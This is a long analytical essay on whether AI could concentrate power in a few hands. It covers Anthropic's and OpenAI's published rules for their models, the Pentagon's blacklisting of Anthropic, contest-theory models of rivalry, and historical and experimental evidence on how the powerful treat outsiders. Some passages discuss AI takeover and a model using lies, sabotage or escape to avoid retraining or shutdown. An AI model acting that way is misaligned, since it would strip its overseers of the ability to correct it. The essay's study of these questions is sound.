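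The argument about extinction is the strongest reason to doubt Davidson's conclusion. But Davidson's point about selection holds whatever the result of the comparison. A thousand people who joined a coup would all have been willing to take part in one, so how they got power would matter more than the group's size.

### What companies tell their models to do

An AI that refused to help with a coup but left government to people would be better than either kind of takeover. Anthropic asked for roughly this in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Claude is to work for Anthropic, businesses that build products on it, and users, and generally to trust them in that order. But it should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

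Anthropic's reasoning resembles selectorate theory. The company wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab has traditionally needed, like a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether they are acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument.

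However, Anthropic also asks Claude not to use lies, sabotage or escape to prevent the company from retraining it or shutting it down, though Claude may object and refuse to take part. Its refusal could therefore stop an executive who could give Claude orders but couldn't change its training. Refusal would be much less effective against the company's whole leadership, who could train a more obedient model. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has some specialised models that don't fully fit it.

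Retraining is a safeguard against an AI with bad values, like the robots in a science-fiction story Yudkowsky mentions, which protect people from harm without regard for their freedom. But retraining would also let a bad ruler remove good values, and nobody has found a way to allow only changes for the better.

OpenAI relies more on ranked rules. Its Model Spec puts the company's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. In 2025 OpenAI added commitments that its models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, and that it won't allow anyone to use them to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. These commitments prohibit much of what a would-be dictator might ask an AI to do, but OpenAI can rewrite them.

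### Whether rulers would accept it

The main objection to this view is that rulers won't tolerate an AI that can refuse them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the closest thing to a test so far.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for all lawful uses, according to the company's court petition (described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei accepted that the military should make operational decisions but argued that current AI wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

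In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label traditionally associated with foreign adversaries. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also held that good motives were no defence, because the law depends only on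 what Anthropic does. In August, a judge in California had struck down a parallel designation under a different law because it violated the company's right to free speech. Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider in October, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

The dispute is an imperfect test because it was over limits that Anthropic set as a company, not over orders that Claude had refused. But a government that won't accept two restrictions from a supplier would probably be even less willing to accept a model that judged the ethics of every order. And if, as the majority reasoned, a company's ability to shape its model is a security risk, a government has grounds to distrust any model with values of its own, however good those values are.

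The ruling lets the Pentagon stop using Claude but doesn't forbid anyone from making or selling an AI that refuses some orders. The Pentagon might also be more willing to accept limits set by Congress than limits set by a supplier. So far, the case shows that a powerful customer can make refusal very expensive. If rivals offer more obedient models, that may be enough to keep an AI that refuses orders out of the places where refusal would matter most.

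### Who chooses the values

Someone would also have to choose the values. Yudkowsky conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Even if an AI followed humanity's extrapolated wishes, programmers would decide whose wishes to count at the start and how to extrapolate them.

Current methods don't avoid this problem. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three: collecting the public's opinions, training on human ratings of a model's answers, and giving the model a written constitution. They conclude that where people reasonably disagree, none of these gives enough reason to think the AI's answers are right, or enough political legitimacy to impose them. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Baum and Steingrüber (2025) consider whether the people affected by an AI should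 choose its values or leave the choice to experts in ethics. Leaving it to experts gives a small group control again. People outside that group get a say if everyone affected chooses, but a majority could still choose values that harm a minority.

Choosing an AI's values differs from giving it orders because the people who write its constitution have to do so in advance and in general terms, and can publish it for anyone to criticise. A minister could privately order an obedient AI to stop paying pensioners in certain districts, but would find it much harder to put that in a public document. Publishing the constitution protects outsiders only if they can check that the company trained the AI on the published values and didn't also secretly train it to obey someone.

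## Whether power can become abundant as goods do

Whether an AI obeys its controllers or acts on shared values, it could make houses, medicine and energy far more plentiful, but it couldn't give everyone more power over everyone else. If two neighbours each get one robot guard, or each get a thousand, neither is better able to give the other orders. In the debate with Herd, cousin_it argued that competition for power would prevent abundance, because it can use up any amount of resources and anyone who refuses to use theirs this way gets taken over. Herd expected the resources left over to become enormous anyway.

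A more hopeful reply is that most people don't want to give orders to their neighbours. They want to be healthy, see their friends and do something worthwhile with their time, and the ability to do these things can grow for everybody at once.

### Power over and power to

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes "power over" from "power to". Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. "Power to" is the ability to do a wide range of things, especially to build a good life. Bales writes about AI systems that seize power for themselves, but people outside a small controlling group could also lose either kind of power to that group.

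Even power over others isn't always a fixed sum, because two parties can gain power over each other at the same time. *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (Read, 2012) credits this point to the political scientist David Baldwin. When two countries begin to trade heavily, for example, each becomes able to hurt the other by stopping. Similarly, an employer can dismiss a worker, and the worker can strike. If AI could do the job, the worker would lose the threat of a strike and the employer would lose nothing. Much of the power that ordinary people have over the powerful is mutual in this way, so AI could destroy it without anybody seizing it.

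### Mills, Parsons and the comparison with credit

Many political theorists still think power is a fixed sum. Early modern governments often thought the same about wealth, and believed that a nation could get rich only by making its neighbours poorer. Economists later gave up that belief.

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that real power in the United States was passing to a small, privileged and irresponsible class. Talcott Parsons, also a sociologist, disputed both Mills's evidence and his idea of power. As Read explains, Parsons thought Mills had treated power as something that one group can have only by keeping it from another. Parsons compared power to wealth, which people have to produce before they can divide it.

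Parsons compared power with bank credit in particular. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, and the bank lends the money to firms, whose investments can make everyone richer. Citizens trust a government by agreeing to obey its laws, and the government can then do things that none of them could do alone. One of Parsons's examples was the New Deal, which expanded the American government's role in the economy in the 1930s. Power can also collapse, as credit does when too many depositors demand their money at once. Parsons thought the anti-communist accusations of the McCarthy years caused such a collapse by undermining the trust that government relied on.

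However, Parsons never explained how more power for a society becomes more power for the people in it. Read compares this to an economist who can track national income but not what a typical household earns. The first states, which appeared around 3000 BC, created a great deal of power in Parsons's sense. But Michael Mann, a sociologist who used Parsons's theory to describe them, thought most of their subjects ended up worse off and stayed because they had no way out.

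The comparison with credit works least well for a ruler with obedient AI. A bank has to keep its depositors' trust because they can take their money out. Citizens can likewise withhold their work, taxes and obedience, but a ruler who needed none of these could carry out huge projects without anybody's trust. The society's power would grow, as Parsons said it could, but a tiny group would hold it, as Mills feared.

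Elections are one way for individuals to share in the growth of power. The theorist Mark Haugaard argues that people who lose an election accept defeat because they keep their ability to act and may win the next one. Read adds that this works only if they have a real chance of winning. Outsiders would have no such chance under a ruler whom nobody can remove.

### Positional goods

A positional good, such as rank, is one whose worth depends on having more of it than others have. The economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term in 1976, used it more broadly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that Hirsch meant any scarce good whose supply can hardly grow without spoiling the good, including Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. Hirsch contrasted these with goods that technology keeps making more plentiful. If thirty people apply for three leadership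 jobs, the three best qualified get them. If all thirty spend two more years studying to compete for those jobs, there are still only three.

Tyssedal notes that competition for such goods is only roughly zero-sum, since a pleasant suburb can usually fit a few more houses. Power over others is more strictly zero-sum. In *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, Pagano reserves the term "positional goods" for goods that one person can have only if somebody else has a negative amount, as a football team can be three goals ahead only if the other team is three behind. Power fits this definition because nobody can command unless somebody obeys. National security can work like this between rival countries. An army protects everyone at home but makes people in the rival country less safe, so the rival builds up its own army. Both countries may end up poorer and no safer.

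People can enjoy only so much comfort, but Pagano argues that the desire to be ahead has no such limit, because any lead lasts only until somebody else catches up. According to *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025), zero-sum contests become more prominent as societies get richer and satisfy basic needs.

Sometimes everyone can win a contest for status. As Read points out, two people can each believe they are better than the other, and both are happy as long as nothing forces them to settle who is right. The danger is that a powerholder will hurt or humiliate someone to prove superiority, and outsiders would be the easiest targets.

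### How much rivals burn

Economists use a simple model to work out how much rivals waste by fighting. There are *n* equal rivals and a prize worth *V*, which could be territory, a market or the resources of space. Each rival chooses how much to spend on weapons, lawyers or lobbying, and can't recover what they spend. Their share of the prize equals their share of the total spending. Corchón notes in *The theory of contests* that this share can also be treated as the chance of winning the whole prize.

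A rival who spends *x* while the others together spend *y* ends up with

*V* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*) − *x*

They gain by spending more until another dollar brings in only a dollar's worth of the prize, which happens when *V* × *y* = (*x* + *y*)². Equal rivals all spend the same amount, so *y* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Each therefore spends *V*(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*², and together they spend

*V* × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

If the prize is worth 100, two rivals each spend 25 and get half the prize, so each ends up with 25. A rival who cut their spending to 16 or raised it to 36 would end up with only 23. Both would be better off if they spent nothing and took 50 each, but then either could grab nearly everything by spending a little.

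| Number of rivals | Share burned | Left from a prize of 100 | Left from a prize of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 50% | 50 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 90% | 10 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 1,000 |

A single ruler has nobody to fight and so uses up none of the prize. With more than one, the share used up in fighting depends on the number of rivals but not on the size of the prize. If the prize grows a thousandfold, ten rivals still use up 90% of it, but the remaining 10% is worth a hundred times the whole original prize.

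Competition therefore doesn't prevent abundance in this model unless something else changes. For cousin_it to be right, the share of the prize left over after the competition has to shrink about as fast as the prize grows. More rivals could do this, but if the prize grew a thousandfold, it would take a thousand times as many rivals to cancel the growth. There could be that many if everyone had an AI capable of taking over the world, which is the case Herd fears most, but not if a handful of governments or companies were competing. The thousands of powerholders in Forethought's models would also use up nearly all of the prize if they fought over it, which gives them another reason to want a government above them.

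### When a small lead wins everything

The waste also depends on how much a rival gains by outspending the others. In the basic model, a rival who spends twice as much as another gets twice as large a share. If they got four times as large a share instead, two rivals would together spend as much as the prize is worth, whatever its size. In the extreme case, which *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* describes as an all-pay auction, the highest spender takes the whole prize and the losers don't recover what they spent. On average, rivals then spend as much in total as the prize is worth, and two rivals spend more than that about half the time. A contest between AIs could be like this if a small lead were enough to win outright, which would make cousin_it's claim much more plausible.

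Evidence from ordinary contests is mixed. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, note that lobbyists often spend very little compared with what they stand to gain, while people in experiments have spent more than the prize was worth. They explain both findings by assuming that each extra unit of winnings is worth less to people than the last. On that assumption, people spend a much smaller share of a prize's value competing for it when the prize is large. For example, if ten rivals valued winnings at the square root of the amount and together spent 90% of a prize's value competing for it, they would spend only about 3% on a prize a thousand times larger.

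This would help Herd's case if powerholders had satiable preferences. But Dickson and colleagues treat the effort of fighting as a separate sacrifice, which doesn't shrink as the prize grows. A ruler with more robots than they could ever use would give up almost nothing by turning the spare ones into an army. Satiable rivals might then waste as many resources on fighting as anyone else, because they would have no better use for them.

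### Whether the leftovers reach outsiders

The rivals keep whatever is left over, however large it is. In the example with ten rivals and a prize of 100,000, a gift of 1% of what they had left would be worth 100, as much as the entire original prize. Herd's reply requires only a little such generosity, provided that outsiders survive the fighting and the rivals can spare the gift.

Whether they can spare it depends on how long the rivalry lasts. If two rulers' wealth grows at the same rate, but one gives away 1% of theirs every year, the generous ruler will be less than 10% behind after ten years and have half as much as the other after 69. Giving would make little difference in a short contest, but over centuries the ruler who gave nothing would probably win, as cousin_it predicts. Herd expects intense competition to be fairly brief, because nobody can put everything into weapons forever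 without using them. However, the competition could end with a ruler using those weapons.

### The jungle economy

Outsiders can also end up with nothing when nothing is wasted. In 2007 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a jungle economy, in which people don't trade and the strong take what they want from the weak. Taking things uses up no resources, and the weak can't join forces. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) added an AI stronger than any person. The AI ends up with everything if it always wants more, but if it wants only a limited amount, people keep the rest.

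A ruler with an obedient AI might be in the same position. If the ruler's preferences were linear, a thousandfold increase in goods would still leave outsiders with nothing. If they were satiable, outsiders could do extremely well, since they would keep everything the ruler didn't want.

Limited wants may not be enough, though. Gans mentions Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips. It might use up everything it could get to make sure it had made a million. Similarly, a ruler who wanted only a palace might spend without limit to avoid any risk of losing it.

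Gans also found a reason an AI might limit its own power. In one version of the model, an AI can become stronger only by building another AI that specialises in gaining power. The new AI would take its maker's resources along with everyone else's, so the first AI is better off not building it. The same danger might deter a human ruler from building a stronger AI, but the danger shrinks as engineers get better at making AI obedient.

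The jungle economy is also too pessimistic in one respect, because weak people do join forces. A ruler could ignore such alliances only if their AI were stronger than all the outsiders together.

### Settling for a smaller share

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that abundance gives rivals a reason to stop competing. Suppose two equally strong countries could fight for control of AI, but the damage would leave the winner with only 100 units of wealth and the loser with none. Each country would get 50 on average by fighting. If they cooperated and avoided the damage, there would be 1,000 units, and even a country that settled for 30% would get 300.

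This works because cooperation makes the total larger. If the winner of a fight got the full 1,000, each country could expect 500 from fighting, and one with linear preferences would turn down a guaranteed 300. One with satiable preferences would probably accept, since going from nothing to 300 would matter more to it than going from 300 to 1,000. A country that mainly wanted to be ahead might refuse in either case, because 300 would leave it behind a rival with 700. Read quotes the international relations theorist Robert Gilpin, who held that even when two states both get richer, the effect on their relative power matters most in politics.

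Such a deal is also between rivals who can hurt one another, so outsiders may get nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the gains could go to only a few. They also describe how one country could come to dominate the rest by claiming resources in space first, without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer. People everywhere might then have more power to live as they liked, even though every other country had lost the power to resist the dominant one.

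### Dependence on a kind ruler

If a generous ruler could stop being generous at any time but never did, many philosophers would still say that the outsiders had lost something important. Bales uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power over someone and, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, counts such power as domination even if nobody ever uses it.

Not all power over others is domination. Bales gives the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and which positions they play. The coach uses this power to help the players, who have agreed to it and can leave the team. Outsiders, by contrast, might never have agreed to the ruler's power and would have nowhere else to go.

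Part of the harm is risk. If a kind ruler had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of turning cruel, a person who lived under that ruler for 80 years would have about an 8% chance of seeing it happen, with no way to stop it. People would also have good reason to flatter the ruler, keep their opinions to themselves and teach their children to do the same, even if the ruler never asked for any of it. On Pettit's view, people would be harmed even without the risk or the flattery, just as a slave whose kind master lets them do whatever they like isn't free, because they still need the master's permission.

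Someone who had escaped from poverty or a violent government might reasonably think this matters little compared with what they had gained. Bales accepts that some people won't regard unused power as disempowerment at all. Herd also argues that even in a democracy, people have little say and don't feel that they have much. But a citizen whose vote hardly matters can usually still go to court or leave the country.

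Dependence also weakens the hopeful reply that "power to" can grow for everyone. Read points out that a person who benefits entirely through someone else's actions doesn't necessarily have much power, as when a slaveholder feeds his slaves well. An outsider who gets a house, an income and medical care from the ruler's AI can do many things, but only as long as the ruler allows it.

### What would settle the matter

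A lot depends on whether rivalry ends, either because one ruler wins or because attacking becomes too hard. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that star systems may be fairly easy to defend, partly because they are so far apart and partly because a cloud of dust could destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. Rivals who had each settled their own part of space might then have little reason to keep arming. But expecting to keep whatever they claimed would also encourage them to race to claim it.

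If rivalry doesn't end by itself, it matters whether rivals can make binding promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse think all major countries would probably prefer a world in which nobody developed biological weapons, but an agreement not to develop them is very hard to check and enforce. Advanced AI might help. For example, two countries could build limits into their automated armies that both could verify, or have an AI enforce a treaty between them. A ruler might use similar technology to make outsiders an unbreakable promise. But nothing would oblige the ruler to make one, and a bad ruler could use the same technology to make threats more credible.

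Outsiders' position also depends on whether they hold anything that powerholders can't take back. A ruler can stop a monthly payment with a single instruction. Cures people have already had and things they have already learned are much harder to take back, but neither would protect them from force. Owning land and machines would make outsiders less dependent, but they would need some power over the ruler to keep that property if the ruler wanted it.

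## How people with power over others have behaved

Nobody has ever held power that no one else could resist, so the evidence on how someone with that power would treat powerless people is indirect. Past rulers needed workers and soldiers, billionaires have to obey the law, and volunteers in experiments control a few dollars for an hour. Their behaviour still bears on Herd's claim that secure people are mostly kind, and on cousin_it's reply that the less people can resist, the worse others treat them.

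### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909. In Belgium he shared power with a parliament, which during his reign restricted child labour and gave every adult man a vote. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State, where he answered to no parliament. His agents there forced villagers to collect rubber, held women hostage until their husbands met the quotas, and let soldiers cut off people's hands. Estimates of the deaths, many of them from disease, range from about a million to ten million or more because nobody had taken a census.

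In cousin_it's view, Leopold's rule of Belgium and the Congo shows that abuse depends mostly on the difference in power, because the same man ruled both. Few historical comparisons hold the ruler's character constant, but a lot else differed between the two places. Leopold never visited the Congo, racism made it easy for Europeans to ignore its people's suffering, and he could get the rubber only by making people collect it. Herd points out that a ruler with robots wouldn't need forced labour. The Belgian reforms are also weak evidence of Leopold's goodwill, since parliament passed them.

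King Leopold II of Belgium was already rich and in little danger of losing his throne at home, but this didn't make him generous. He spent much of the Congo's profits on grand buildings in Belgium. The Congo Free State ended when campaigners in Britain and America publicised the atrocities and the Belgian parliament took the colony away from him. If nobody could resist a ruler, no parliament could rescue the people under him.

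In the debate with Herd, cousin_it also mentioned Native Americans, whose labour the early United States didn't need. Settlers wanted their land, and in the 1830s the federal government drove tens of thousands of them west of the Mississippi. Thousands died. Their position is closer to that of people whose work AI has replaced, because those people would still occupy land that somebody else might want. However, the example doesn't favour a large controlling group over a small one, because the government that expelled the Native Americans answered to a broad electorate of white men, many of whom wanted the land.

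### Famine in India

Famines killed many millions of people in India under British rule. The last great one, in Bengal in 1943, killed about three million. According to cousin_it, famines stopped as soon as India became independent in 1947, which shows the benefit of giving power to the people it affects.

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply during the 1943 famine was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. People starved because wartime inflation had pushed the price of rice beyond what farm labourers could pay. Sen later argued that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press, because newspapers report hunger early and voters punish governments that ignore it. China had neither democracy nor a free press between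 1958 and 1961, when famine killed tens of millions.

Critics dispute both parts of the argument. Some think Bengal had a serious crop failure that Sen's figures don't show. Olivier Rubin, in *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009), argued that elected governments have also failed to prevent famine, as in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67 and in Malawi in 2002. The timing is also less clear-cut than cousin_it suggests. For about four decades before 1943, India had no famine as large as those of the 1890s, even though Britain still ruled it. Railways and better relief had already helped.

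Sen also saw a limit to what democracy had achieved. Voters and newspapers had made Indian governments respond to sudden disasters, but not to the everyday hunger that killed more people. He and Jean Drèze calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's ordinary death rate exceeded China's by enough to cause more deaths every eight years than China's famine had.

Officials could see people dying in the streets of Calcutta during the Bengal famine of 1943, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle to helping them. The government never formally declared a famine, a step that would have obliged it to organise relief. Britain was at war and put other uses of its ships first. A ruler with a superintelligence would know about a famine in time and could end it at almost no cost. Such abundance would remove the excuse of competing needs, but it would not make an indifferent ruler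 want to help.

### States that live on oil

A government with a lot of oil can fund itself without taxing many people, much as a ruler with AI could. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He thought their rulers used the money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces.

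But countries with oil may differ from others in ways that would have made them autocracies anyway. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to account for this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following each country over time, with data going back as far as 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hid a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil. After governments took over the industry, oil did make autocracies less likely to become democratic. This explanation makes sense because oil can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if the ruler gets the money. It also suggests that oil mainly helps existing autocracies survive, a narrower claim than that it destroys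 democracies.

Norway was a stable democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. It has saved much of the revenue in a public fund worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per resident. When Equatorial Guinea found large offshore fields in the 1990s, Teodoro Obiang had ruled for over a decade since seizing power in a coup. The country's average income soon became one of the highest in Africa, but about three-quarters of the population were still poor in 2006, according to a national survey. In 2017, a French court convicted Obiang's son, the vice-president, of embezzlement for spending public money on a mansion and a collection of sports cars in Paris.

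Comparing two countries can't prove much, and these two already differed in education and wealth before the oil. Herd could add that Obiang isn't secure, since he has faced several coup plots. The Gulf monarchies are more encouraging. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates give their citizens free healthcare and well-paid government jobs and tax them very little, but only about one resident in ten is a citizen. Many of the rest are migrant workers. The government can deport them, and some employers have taken their passports or withheld their wages. The rulers may be generous to citizens because they see them as their own people or because citizens could cause trouble, but either reason gives noncitizens much less protection.

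### Dividing money with someone who can't refuse

In a dictator game, one person gets some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has to accept the decision. The two usually don't learn who the other is. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred such studies. On average, people gave away about 28% of the money. Around 36% of people gave nothing, and 5% gave everything.

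Since the stranger can't retaliate, this is some evidence that people share even when they aren't afraid. But when the economist John List also let people take a dollar from the stranger, the proportion who gave anything fell from 71% to 35%. Engel's analysis found no significant effect of such an option, but when Zhang and Ortmann rechecked it in 2014, they found that the option substantially reduces giving. Some people may give in the ordinary game only because keeping everything is the meanest thing they can do, and a ruler would always have meaner options.

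People also give less in private, about half as much when even the experimenters can't tell who gave what. In one experiment, the average gift rose to 52% of the money when givers could see the recipients and hear them say something about themselves. A ruler could keep almost anything private, and would never meet most of the people affected.

These players also had a use for the money, whereas Herd's ruler would hardly miss anything given away. Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy tested something closer to that situation by giving Dutch millionaires €100 to divide. Millionaires paired with someone on a low income gave away 71% on average, and 46% gave all of it. They were less generous when the recipient could refuse the offer and leave both with nothing, according to Maastricht University's *Millionaires are happy to give*. The researchers think the possibility of refusal put the millionaires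 in the mood to negotiate.

This is probably the best experimental evidence for Herd. People who barely needed the money gave most of it away, and they gave more when the other person had no power. But they knew that researchers were watching, and €100 matters little to a millionaire. They would probably give strangers a smaller share of their fortunes than the 71% they gave here.

### Giving people more power

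A dictator game shows what people do with a fixed amount of power, whereas Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues varied the amount in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. They randomly chose 162 Swiss business students as leaders, who divided money between themselves and either one or three followers. A leader could accept the standard split, give up a little so that the followers gained more, or take extra at the followers' expense. For every 5 points a leader took, the followers lost 6 in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, to take three times as much.

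| Leader's position | Chance of taking extra |
|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% |
| One follower, four options | 59% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% |

In a second experiment, students said beforehand what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% thought a leader should take extra, and the experimenters told everyone so. They then made 168 students leaders for 15 rounds, and gave 72 of them more followers after the fifth round and the greedier option after the tenth. Among leaders who had opposed taking extra, 47% of those with less power never took extra in the last ten rounds, compared with only 19% of those who gained power. Students who scored well on a test of honesty behaved better at the start, but gaining power affected them as much as it affected other students. It affected students with high testosterone more.

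The leaders were chosen at random, which matters because people who seek power may be worse to begin with. The results therefore suggest that power itself made ordinary students behave worse. But two changes in the design might also have tempted people who felt no more powerful than before. With three followers instead of one, each follower lost 20 points instead of 60 when the leader took 50, which may have felt less harmful. The fourth option also offered a bigger reward.

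Even so, a ruler's decisions would often have the same features, with a large gain for the ruler and a small loss for each of many people. The main reason to doubt that the result applies to rulers is that the money mattered more to the students. They could earn up to $98, a lot for a student, while a ruler with unlimited wealth would gain nothing by taking a little more from everyone. A ruler would still be tempted to take things that stay scarce, such as land or status.

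Other studies found that power made people more responsible. *Noblesse oblige emerges (with time)* (Tost, Wade-Benzoni and Johnson, 2015) reports four experiments on how people with power treat future generations. In one, half of 222 participants wrote about a time they had power over somebody. According to *Power can increase generosity to future generations, according to research* (Phillips, 2015), they were then more likely to favour a charity with long-term benefits over one that met an immediate need. In another, half of 465 people did the same writing task and then decided who should get a possible $1,000 bonus. Those who remembered having power were more likely to leave a larger sum for another person later. In a third, participants who controlled their teammates' tasks set aside more of any future lottery winnings for a teammate.

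Tost and colleagues think power reminded people that others depended on them. Tost and Johnson (2019) similarly concluded in *The prosocial side of power* that managers may feel responsible for subordinates partly because they know the subordinates depend on them. If this sense of responsibility grows with dependence, a ruler of eight billion completely dependent people might feel it very strongly.

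These studies give only limited support for that conclusion. Most participants only recalled having power, and much of the money was hypothetical. Bendahan and colleagues criticise this kind of experiment because participants may guess what the researchers hope to find. Wade-Benzoni says that earlier research on dealings between people living at the same time usually found that power made them more selfish. A ruler might feel a duty to people living a thousand years from now and still neglect those alive today, as some revolutionaries have.

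### One person or a group

Each witness to an emergency is less likely to help when there are others, but the victim needs only one of them to act. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, worked out when a victim is better off with one witness than with several.

In the model, anyone can help at a cost *c*. A moral person values the victim's rescue at *b*, which is more than *c*, and so would always help if alone. Other people never help. A lone witness therefore helps with a probability equal to the share of moral people in the population. In a large group, each moral person sometimes leaves the job to somebody else, and the chance that at least one of them helps is close to

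1 − *c* ÷ *b*

as long as the group has more than a few moral members. If helping costs a fifth of what a moral person thinks the rescue is worth, a large group helps about 80% of the time. One person does better than that only if more than 80% of people are moral.

Campos-Mercade tested this with 378 people in Hamburg. One, two or three players each had €10, and any of them could pay €3 to ensure that a recipient with nothing got €5. Players who had paid when they were alone counted as moral. In pools where only one player in six was moral, the recipient was 19 percentage points more likely to get the money from a pair than from one player, and 29 points more likely from a group of three. In pools where all six were moral, the recipient was 18 points less likely to get it from a pair than from one player, and 9 points less likely from a group of three. The recipient was equally likely to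 get the money from one player or a group when about five in six were moral.

Campos-Mercade then looked at 80 earlier studies of people helping in real or staged emergencies. A group was more likely to help in 48 of them and a lone person in 32. The lone person again tended to have the advantage when more than about 80% of lone people helped. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a study that by chance overestimated how often lone people help would also overestimate their advantage over a group.

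Herd thinks that looking after everybody would require almost no sacrifice from a ruler, which may be the most useful part of the model for outsiders. If one powerholder in a hundred is moral, a group of a thousand almost certainly includes several, and the main danger is that each leaves the job to the others. If the sacrifice were a thousandth of what they thought the job was worth, that would happen only about 0.1% of the time. A small sacrifice wouldn't make a single ruler any more likely to be moral, so it helps the case for a larger group more than the case for a single ruler, unless nearly everyone is moral.

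This works only if members can act alone, as a cruel one could too, and if nobody undoes what the generous ones do.

Some good outcomes need everybody to contribute. In *Preferences for Giving Versus Preferences for Redistribution*, Mollerstrom, Strulov-Shlain and Taubinsky (2021) assigned 1,600 online participants to groups of 4 or 200. Half of each group would be rich, with $3.50, and half poor, with 10 cents. Before learning which they were, participants decided what they would do if rich. They could give up about a dollar so that the poor members shared an extra dollar, or vote to make every rich member give up that amount so that each poor member got a dollar.

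| Decision | Group of 4 | Group of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Give to all the poor members | 33% | 15% |
| Give to one poor member chosen at random | 43% | 34% |
| Give to a "paired" poor member | 51% | 49% |
| Vote for everyone rich to give | 51% | 49% |

People were less willing to give on their own in a large group, where their dollar would add only a cent to each poor person's money, but their support for redistribution hardly changed. This fits Forethought's argument that people with only a little concern for strangers will accept a tax even if they would never give the money voluntarily. But about half voted against redistribution, even with so little at stake, so a large group with the power to tax itself might not use it.

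In the large groups, giving to one person rose from 34% to 49% when the instructions called that person a partner instead of a random member of the group. An AI that described outsiders to its ruler as individuals might get them better treatment than one that reported statistics, though the ruler could still ask for the statistics.

### What the very rich give away

Billionaires come closest to having more than they could ever use. According to Forbes' *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva*, the 400 richest Americans had given away at least $366 billion over their lifetimes by 2026. That was 4.4% of their wealth, down from 5% in 2024. In a year, their wealth had grown by $1.4 trillion and their recorded giving by $47 billion, or about $3 for every $100 they gained.

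Individual giving varied widely around the average. More than 40% of them had given less than 1% of their fortunes, and Forbes put 45 people at or near zero. Only 13 had given at least 20%. George Soros had given 74%, and Warren Buffett 33.5%. Elon Musk, the richest person in the world, had given 0.06%, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*, which used Forbes figures from February. Of the 12 richest Americans, only Buffett had given more than 10%.

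Forbes counts only money that has reached charities, so it leaves out promises and money still in foundations, and it may miss secret gifts. But promises may not reliably predict what people will give. Signers of the Giving Pledge promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. By 2025, only nine of 256 had done so, according to Fortune (2025). Many of the others are still alive and may yet keep their word.

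Charitable giving doesn't always go to powerless people. Infobae's *Quiénes son los mayores filántropos de Estados Unidos y cuánto dinero donaron* (2026) summarizes Forbes' list of the 25 largest donors, whose causes range from democracy and housing for homeless people to mathematics. Alphabet's Sergey Brin has given heavily to research on Parkinson's disease, which his mother had. A cure would help millions of people, but people with other illnesses would depend on another billionaire having a similar reason to give. Those 25 donors had together given 14% of their fortunes, which shows how much the total depends on a few people.

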